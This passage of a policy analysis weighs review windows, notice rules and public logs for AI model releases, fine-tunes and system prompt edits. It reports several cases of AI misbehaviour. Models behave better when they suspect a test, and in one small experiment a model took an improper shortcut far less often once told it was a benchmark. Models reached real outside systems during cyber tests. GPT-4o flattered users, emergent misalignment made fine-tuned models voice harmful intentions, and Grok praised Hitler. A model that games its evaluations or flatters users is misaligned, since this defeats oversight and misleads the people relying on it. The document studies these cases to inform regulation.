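| 30 days | 27 November | 18 December | 2 or 3 |
| 90 days | 26 January | 16 February | About 7 |

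A fixed window delays every model equally, so Neon would still follow Carbon by three weeks. But with a 90-day wait, a developer would probably withdraw Carbon and file only Neon, because Neon, the better model, would be ready long before Carbon's window closed. Users would keep an older model for longer, and the reviewer would get fewer files with bigger changes in each. A 14-day window avoids this but is too short for a reviewer like Larkspur's.

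No official register lists the releases of 2026, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together released at least 18 models. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), and then the four Gemini 4 models. Anthropic released at least seven: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, counting each Mythos model and its Fable version once. OpenAI released at least three: GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A 30-day window on every release would have covered all of these, as well as Anthropic's smaller models and those from Meta and xAI.

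The count falls to 14 if Google's Flash models don't qualify as frontier models. Google designs them to be fast and cheap, but in early September, when its flagship was months late, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than any other Google model on Artificial Analysis's index. A rule that exempted all of a company's cheaper models would have missed the most capable model Google was offering.

Eighteen files a year is a light load compared with the nearly 2,000 that the American merger agencies handle. If each file took ten people three weeks, about a dozen staff could handle all eighteen if they were spread evenly over the year. But rival developers tend to launch models in response to each other, so files would bunch together. A regulator would need spare staff for a month like November, or a way to spend less time on simple files.

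### What a reviewer can learn in a month

The best evidence on how long such reviews take comes from METR, which has examined several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was dated 11 February, and METR (2026) published its review 29 days later, on 12 March. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, so the report changed while METR was reviewing it.

Later reviews took longer to appear. Anthropic published its next major report on 14 August. METR's review of the section on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, came out 67 days after the report, and its review of the section on automated research came out 83 days after. The reviewers may have been doing other work for some of that time.

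*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says the August report covered models up to 15 July, before Anthropic released Opus 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz commented that even a one-month lag now seems long. Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5 by the time METR finished its second review on 5 November, and Mythos 5.2 came out four days later.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review as "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

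That finding is useful to a regulator because it suggests that the company's evidence will become less reassuring as its models improve. But it falls well short of showing that a particular model is safe. A reviewer with the same file and a 30-day deadline would have had little basis for objecting to these models or for being confident in the next ones.

More access helps assessors, though outsiders may not see what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator could demand the same data by law. It would still have to keep trade secrets out of its published reasons, so competitors and the public would have to accept some of its decisions without seeing all the evidence.

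Time and access can't solve every problem, because some models suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how oversight is getting more difficult.

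A model may notice a test and behave normally anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure that counts a transcript only if awareness of the test seems to have shaped one of the model's choices. The measure counted 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic didn't report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

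A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, a reviewer who saw only the 7% rate would underestimate the problem almost fivefold.

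Extending the review window to 90 days wouldn't help, because a model that recognises a test on day 10 will probably recognise it on day 80. Reviewers could instead run each test with and without hints that the model is being tested and compare the results, or ask for records of how the model behaves in real work. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws, are more reliable. If a model breaks into a test network, it has that ability even if it recognised the test, though a model that fails might be holding back.

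The reviewer may also be unable to run some tests when a model is filed. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after models acted against real people in the July tests, an incident it has since investigated (AISI, 2026). On 1 October, more than a month after reporting the incident, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. Under a strict 30-day window, a model filed on the first day of the pause could have gone on sale without the paused tests.

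Despite these limits, an objection window of about 30 days suits a new frontier model reasonably well. It gives reviewers time to find missing tests and measure the model's most dangerous abilities, and the developer still knows its release date. In the earlier break-even example, such a window does at least as much good as harm if reviewers catch at least 30% of harmful models. The law should let the regulator pause the clock if it can't run an essential test, but should cap the pause so that a laboratory failure can't block the release indefinitely.

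### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, without giving it a new name. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people and praised bad ideas, and users posted replies in which it applauded someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

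OpenAI explained on 2 May how the fault got through its checks. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably rewarded agreeable answers. The update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and released the update.

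Under a notify-only rule, OpenAI would have filed a notice on 25 April and released the update the same day. Users would have noticed the flattery within two days, as they did, and OpenAI would have withdrawn the update before an official had read much of the filing. The regulator would not have caught the fault in time, but it could later have compared the filing with the outcome and told other developers to watch for the same fault.

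With a 30-day window, the update would have gone out on 25 May at the earliest. The reviewer would have seen good scores and a favourable user trial. The testers' doubts would have been the best clue, but the reviewer might not have seen them unless the form required OpenAI to include them. Researchers had published tests for flattery by 2023, so a reviewer with a broad checklist might have asked for one, while a reviewer checking only whether the model helped with weapons or hacking would have had no reason to.

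If the reviewer had missed the flattery, users would have spotted it around 27 May, and OpenAI would have wanted to restore the old version on 28 May. If the rule applied to every change, the restoration would also have required a 30-day window, and the flattery would have lasted until 27 June. Any waiting period for updates therefore needs an exception that lets a developer return immediately to a version the regulator has already seen.

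Prior approval would have caught the fault only if the regulator's standards had covered flattery. Otherwise OpenAI would have submitted the same encouraging results, and officials would probably have approved the update. OpenAI could then have pointed to the approval when users complained.

The delay from a waiting period would also have been out of proportion to the harm. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A 30-day window on each would have added 150 days of waiting in total, to prevent a fault that lasted about four days. The fault may have seriously harmed vulnerable people in that time, but quickly reversing the update protected them more reliably than a review that did not test for flattery would have.

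A silent update usually needs only notice filed on the day of release, as long as the regulator can suspend the update and the developer can restore the previous version. An update needs more than notice if it makes the model more dangerous in ways that restoring the previous version can't undo. The developer has to test for this before release, because the name and size of the change won't reveal it. Under METR's template, developers run lighter tests after each stage of later training. If an update crossed a set limit on those tests, the law could require a full review window before release instead of notice.

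### Models that staff use before release

All these examples tie their timing to a model's public release. By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months. In August, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Staff "heavily used" it to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A law triggered by public release would not have required a filing for Model 2.

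Some of the clearest harm in 2026 happened at this stage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a contractor had mistakenly connected the models to the open internet. The earliest case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, months after the finished model had gone on sale.

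AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Still, an earlier filing might not have prevented the January incident, because a reviewer could have read everything about the model without learning that a contractor had misconfigured a network. Rules on secure test environments would have addressed the cause more directly.

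Developers already do some checking before internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process for this stage. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a criticism that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Outsiders can examine internal use if companies cooperate, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did voluntarily for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

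A legislature that wanted to cover internal use would have to say when that use begins. Training produces a series of unfinished versions, and engineers try them out every day. METR's template, which draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, offers more practical moments for a check, including when a developer gives new teams access to the model, connects it to new tools, or uses it to run significant internal operations.

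The main objection is that a wait at any of these points would slow research, including safety research. Filings about unreleased models would also be a valuable target for spies and competitors. Requiring notice without a wait would avoid the delay, but the filings would still be a target. Officials would at least have known that a model stronger than anything on sale was helping to build its successors. A full waiting period is harder to justify until reviewers can say what they would look for in a model that only its developer uses.

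### Publishing the weights

Suppose Larkspur offers a model through its website on 1 March and publishes the weights on 1 September. If the law covers only the release of new models, the regulator reviews the March launch but has no authority over the September release. Yet Larkspur can't reverse the September release, unlike the March launch, and it lets others remove the filters and train the model further.

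Publishing weights should therefore be a separate trigger for review, even if the model has been on sale for months. It is also the strongest case for prior approval, since a suspension order would come too late, and if the regulator missed a deadline to object, the release would be as final as if it had consented. Six months of ordinary use would give the reviewer some evidence, but only about the model with its filters in place. The reviewer would also need to test the model without them, along with versions that testers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

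Opponents point out that researchers and small companies depend on published weights, and that blocking the release of Larkspur's weights protects few people if an equally capable foreign model is already available for download. The regulator could therefore consider how much a new set of weights adds to what anyone can already get. METR's template applies similar reasoning to theft, requiring strong protection only for models at least as capable as one whose weights are public. The weakness of this approach is that when the least careful developer publishes a more capable model's weights, the standard drops for every other developer.

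### Compute, capability or test results

After lawmakers choose the event that triggers oversight, they must decide which models are dangerous enough to be covered. Developers know a model's training compute in advance, but better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach the same level of ability. METR's template uses "effective compute", which adjusts for such improvements, and calls for a check each time it doubles. Developers estimate this adjustment themselves, so the measure lacks some of the certainty that made training compute attractive.

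A capability threshold describes what the model can do. One example in METR's template is the ability to solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Such a threshold is much closer to the actual danger, but people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research is progress at twice the pace from before AI began to speed it up. The company said in August that it hadn't reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also updated the threshold in the same Risk Report, which a company couldn't do if the law set it.

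A fixed test score would leave less room for argument, but tests become outdated as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. A statute that named one of those tests would have needed amending within a year or two.

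De Mooy's combination of a compute screen and capability tests is therefore the most workable option, if the regulator can replace a test without new legislation. A new test should apply only to filings received after the change.

### Staged release and the "similarly safe" exemption

In a staged release, a few customers get the model first, and the public gets it later if nothing goes wrong. This can expose faults and give defenders a head start, as with OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. A law would need to set how long each stage lasts and who may take part, or the first stage could become an approval process without rules.

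Early users also differ from the public. Twenty security firms will find different problems than 500 million people seeking personal advice. Even when the trial group is representative, the developer may measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it took users' liking for the GPT-4o update as a good sign. A staged release is most useful when someone checks what the model did as well as how satisfied users were.

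The quickest route for a successor model is an exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. METR's template excuses such models from outside evaluation and from reassessment every six months. Neon looks like a good candidate because it scored one point above Carbon on Artificial Analysis's general index. Fourteen days might be enough for the reviewer to confirm that Neon's dangerous abilities had barely changed.

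But a general index doesn't measure danger, and price matters too. Neon costs about 17% less per task than Carbon, so an attacker could make about 20% more attempts for the same money. It also finishes each task about 40% faster. Comparing only what the two models can do in a single attempt would leave out both changes.

Repeated use of the exemption creates the same gradual drift as in medical devices, and the current release pace would speed it up. At one model every 12 days, a developer could release about 30 in a year, each barely different from the last. Every successor should therefore be compared with the last fully reviewed model, so that small gains eventually add up to a difference that ends the exemption.

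## Fine-tuned models and system prompt changes

Only a few developers release frontier models, but thousands of other companies and individuals fine-tune them. Companies edit system prompts even more often and can usually restore the old text within minutes.

### How many fine-tunes there are

People fine-tune another company's model in two main ways. A customer can upload examples to a commercial service, which trains and hosts a private version of the model. Or a developer can download published weights and train them further, and may then post the result on a public hub.

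*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. These figures are old, and they don't show how many customers fine-tuned anything. But if one in ten of those 18,000 organisations made one fine-tune a month, they would produce 21,600 a year, more than ten times the number of mergers American companies report.

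### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

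Suppose Larkspur trained its model with 9 × 10^25 operations. A hospital that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than 3 × 10^25 operations, which is three times the AI Act's threshold for treating a model trained from scratch as a systemic-risk model.

If the hospital doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses one third of the Act's threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. A fine-tune using 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore make the hospital a provider only if Larkspur kept its figure secret.

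The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same examples takes more computing power, so a fixed threshold would have treated identical changes differently depending on the model's size.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes and new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and assess the risks of its version. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines aren't legally binding.

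It is less clear who is responsible for smaller changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible. It sees an exception if the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. In later guidance from the Commission's AI Office, summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, how much control each company has over the result is also a factor.

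A small fine-tune can create new legal duties if it changes what people use the model for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that repurposing a system can move it into a higher risk tier. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants may therefore face the Act's rules for high-risk systems, even if the fine-tuning used little computing power.

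### The fixed threshold in SB 1047

California came close to adopting a fixed threshold in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June version of the bill, under which anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. A smaller fine-tune would have counted as a "covered model derivative". Before releasing a model, the original developer would have needed reasonable safeguards to stop both the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

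For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold was close to the EU's one third. But for a model trained with 10^27, the EU threshold rises to 3.3 × 10^26, while California's would have stayed at the same number of operations, equal to 3% of the original training compute. The Californian rule would have covered more fine-tunes as models grew, although the bill would have let a new state agency raise the threshold from 2027.

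### Misalignment from a few thousand examples

Both thresholds are based on the assumption that a fine-tune matters more when it uses more computing power. An experiment published by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 is strong evidence against relying on that assumption.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes replied that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, though the fine-tuning examples contained no such statements. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

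The rates depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the model gave misaligned answers to eight questions 20% of the time, but the researchers had picked those questions for their interesting results. On the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how widespread the behaviour was.

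Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, and collected more than a million responses. In one test, models had to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. A large DeepSeek model trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

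Each open model was trained on only 5,400 examples, in a single pass. At 500 words per example, that would be 2.7 million words. For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If the developer had originally trained the model on 10 trillion words, a customer would need about 3.3 trillion words to reach the EU threshold, more than a million times as many as in this set.

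Even so, emergent misalignment is not inevitable. Only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned in both runs, and those two were very large. Misalignment also tended to appear late. In one run, the DeepSeek model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 without becoming significantly misaligned. The average share learned before significant misalignment was also 93% across the affected runs, so a developer that checks the model during training can often stop in time.

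*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the effect more consistently. All four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three sets of examples, which included bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Extra training beforehand on examples of well-behaved AI didn't prevent this. Different training examples may partly explain why Schreiber and Goldstein's results differ, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a particular model won't be affected.

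A single test score wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. The paper also cites research in which models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training examples.

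Small fine-tunes can also weaken a model's safeguards against harmful requests, sometimes without the customer intending it. A compute threshold is easy to check, and it identifies companies with the money and staff to handle a filing. But it is almost useless for judging whether a fine-tune is safe.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, suggests measuring changes in behaviour directly, by comparing either two models' abilities across many tasks or their answers to each question. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that a total score hides. For example, two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly have the same score, even if they behave differently by getting different questions wrong.

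Such tests take more work than counting operations, and they don't settle how much change is too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers.

### Who should answer for a fine-tune

Original developers are the easiest companies to regulate because there are few of them and they know their models best. Williams and colleagues describe several duties a law could impose on them, including vetting customers before allowing large modifications, checking fine-tuning data for weapons-related material, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Developers could also leave a safety margin in their original assessment for the changes customers are likely to make.

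These duties work reasonably well on a commercial service, where the developer runs the training and can switch off the fine-tuned model. They are much weaker for published weights, because the developer never sees what people do with the weights. A strict duty could also lead developers to forbid useful changes, or give them an excuse to refuse customers that compete with them.

Regulating modifiers lets officials act against the person who made a dangerous change. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model through a website may have no access to its weights and little idea how the developer trained it. Thousands of modifiers would also need to find people who can test models properly. Williams and colleagues expect that duties on original developers will be necessary, and would add duties on modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

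Verified cases of serious harm from fine-tunes are "surprisingly scarce" (Williams et al.), partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. That is a reason not to require thousands of filings before anyone knows what to look for in them.

A class exemption would spare most people who modify models from filing. Membership in the class has to be easy to check and closely related to risk. An exemption for companies with fewer than 50 employees would be easy to check but poorly related to risk, since a team of three can make a dangerous fine-tune. A better class would cover private fine-tunes that stay on the original developer's servers, keep the developer's filters switched on and pass its safety tests.

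Requiring notice above a compute threshold would add little. The regulator would learn about the few companies that modify a model on a huge scale and could ask them for test results, but a fine-tune on 5,400 examples would fall below the threshold. The rule would therefore need a second trigger, such as a dangerous test result or training on material about biological weapons.

Regulators could approve a predetermined change plan for a whole fine-tuning service, as they do for medical devices. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate the effects of fine-tuning well enough for this to work. They know of no method for reliably bounding how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. More encouragingly, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity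 before fine-tuning could help predict which test questions would later draw misaligned answers, though this is well short of a guarantee.

However, a plan doesn't have to predict the result if it specifies how to test it. Larkspur could promise to run 500 fixed questions on every customer's fine-tune and withhold any version that fails. It could run them automatically, so a bank might wait an hour instead of a month. Because of emergent misalignment, the questions would have to go well beyond the customer's task. A fine-tune for writing code would need tests of deception and violence as well as programming.

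This combination looks better than requiring a filing for each fine-tune. The developer would be responsible for its service under one plan, and customers within the exempt class would file nothing. The main gap is published weights. No plan binds the people who download them, so the review before publication has to allow for the fine-tunes those people might make.

### Grok's missing and misplaced instructions

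Two incidents at xAI in 2025 showed that system prompts raise different problems. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on the social network X, so a faulty instruction in its system prompt can affect public posts immediately.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The modified prompt instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The strange replies continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

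The person who made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to strengthen its checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

xAI didn't name the person. Grok had also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that the company hadn't clarified whether the same edit was responsible. Outsiders couldn't check, because nobody had published the prompt before the incident.

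The second incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated some of the software that feeds instructions to Grok. xAI said the update accidentally restored old instructions. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

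xAI blamed three instructions in particular. One told Grok not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct", another to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, they made Grok more likely to echo hateful posts. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

By then, xAI had been publishing its prompts for almost two months. But Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the published history didn't contain the line about political correctness. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

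### Testing the procedures on a prompt edit

A few days later, xAI changed the system prompt of its new Grok 4 model to reduce two problems. When users asked for Grok's surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" joke. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had said. xAI posted the details of the change on GitHub, as Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July.

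The table applies each procedure to these three changes, treating 15 July as the date of the repair.

| | Unauthorised edit, 14 May | Old instructions return, 7 July | Urgent repair, 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Nobody files, so no official sees it | Nobody files, because the change is accidental | Waits for a decision |
| 30-day objection window | Same | Same | Takes effect on 14 August |
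| Notify-only, filed by hand | Same | Same | Takes effect at once |
| Notify-only, with an automatic log | The log records the edit | The log records the old text if it covers everything sent to the model | Takes effect at once |

Prior approval and the window work worst when a change is urgent, because they delay the repair. They also have no effect on the two harmful changes, since a person who evades the company's own review won't notify a regulator either. A legal duty to file might make the company improve its internal controls, but so would a penalty for letting unreviewed edits through.

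If xAI had filed the July instructions, a reviewer might have found them crude but wouldn't necessarily have expected them to make Grok praise Hitler. xAI itself needed several experiments to work out which lines were responsible. Officials would therefore have to test each prompt on a wide range of posts, which is a lot of work for text that the company may replace within a week.

An exception for restoring an earlier version wouldn't have covered the repair, because xAI wrote new instructions. A broader exception for urgent changes would help, but companies would have good reason to describe every edit as urgent. In the earlier break-even example, even a one-day wait for a prompt edit cost 20 times the harm it prevented.

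A prompt edit is also less likely than a fine-tune to give dangerous people a new ability. It rarely does, because most users can type similar instructions themselves. The exception is an edit that loosens restrictions for everyone. The developer should test such an edit before releasing it, and treat it as an update to the model if it crosses a danger threshold.

Editing the system prompt also can't always fix a model. After the July incident, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). A regulator that monitored only system prompts would miss faults that come from training.

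### Which companies publish their prompts

Few large developers publish their system prompts. In its May 2025 article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, The Verge reported that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies it checked that did so. Anthropic began posting dated versions of the prompts for its Claude apps in 2024, so readers could compare them.

xAI still listed a public collection of prompts on GitHub in October 2025, covering both the Grok assistant and the bot on X. About 3,600 GitHub users had bookmarked it. GitHub keeps a history of changes to each file, but as Willison's discovery showed, that history records only what the company uploads.

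Both companies publish prompts voluntarily, decide which products to cover, and can stop at any time. A published prompt may not include all the instructions a model receives, because other software may add text before the user's message arrives.

### The case for a public log

A legal duty could make these records more reliable. Whenever a large developer changed the system prompt for a widely used product, its software would automatically publish the new text, the time of the change, and the products affected. The developer could use the new prompt immediately, but a regulator could order it to restore an earlier version if the new one created a serious danger.

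The log would have helped in both Grok incidents. In May, someone who saw an odd reply about South Africa could have found the new instruction the same morning, rather than waiting two days for xAI's explanation. In July, researchers could have seen the old lines return overnight. They might not have predicted the result, but once the posts began, they would have known to check those lines for the cause.

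A log also makes it harder for a company to change a chatbot's politics quietly. An employee who wants to add a favourable line about the owner has to expect journalists to read it. The regulator has to do almost nothing to deter such changes, because outsiders do most of the reading.

The suspension power would matter less often. xAI disabled the bot within 16 hours, long before the European Commission, for example, could normally have restricted it. The power is mainly useful when a company refuses to withdraw a dangerous prompt or keeps restoring it.

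The suspension power would also need narrow limits. Both Grok incidents involved political speech, and an official who could suspend any "harmful" prompt might use that power against a chatbot that criticised the government. In the United States, such an order would probably violate the First Amendment. A legislature could avoid much of this danger by allowing suspension only for specified threats, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and leaving offensive opinions to public criticism. This narrower power would not have covered either Grok incident, though the log would have.

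### Secrecy, gaming and volume

Companies may object that a prompt contains trade secrets or describes their defences. For example, attackers could read a list of phrases that trigger a security check and avoid them. Regulators could reasonably let companies remove sensitive passages from the public version, as long as the regulator receives the full text. But these objections are a weak reason to keep the whole prompt secret, since users often persuade chatbots to reveal their instructions anyway. Before the May incident, an xAI engineer said that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do.

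A harder problem is that a company could keep an instruction out of the log by training the model to follow it or having another program insert it. Something similar happened by accident in July, when the harmful lines came from old code and were absent from the published prompts. The law should therefore cover all standing text that a developer sends to the model before the user's message, whichever program adds it. Instructions trained into the weights would fall under the rules for model updates.

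Officials can use software to highlight what changed in a log of prompt edits, and they can search the history after a complaint. They don't need to read every entry, which would overwhelm them. A developer with 20 products that edits each prompt weekly would produce 1,040 entries a year, most of them about formatting or new features. A company might try to hide an important change among hundreds of trivial ones, but this works much less well when anyone can search the text.

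Prompts that differ by customer are the strongest reason to limit the duty. Thousands of businesses write their own instructions for the same model, and a bank's prompt may contain confidential rules about fraud. If all these prompts were published, private information would be exposed and the public would learn very little. A developer may also assemble a different prompt for each user, adding the date, the user's location or notes from earlier conversations.

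The log could instead contain the template that all users share, with labels marking where personal details go. Business customers could keep their own prompts privately for, say, two years and show them to the regulator if something went wrong. Developers often test two versions of a prompt on different groups of users, and the log should include both, with the share of users who receive each. Otherwise, a company could publish the version it gives to 1% of users without disclosing the one everyone else receives.
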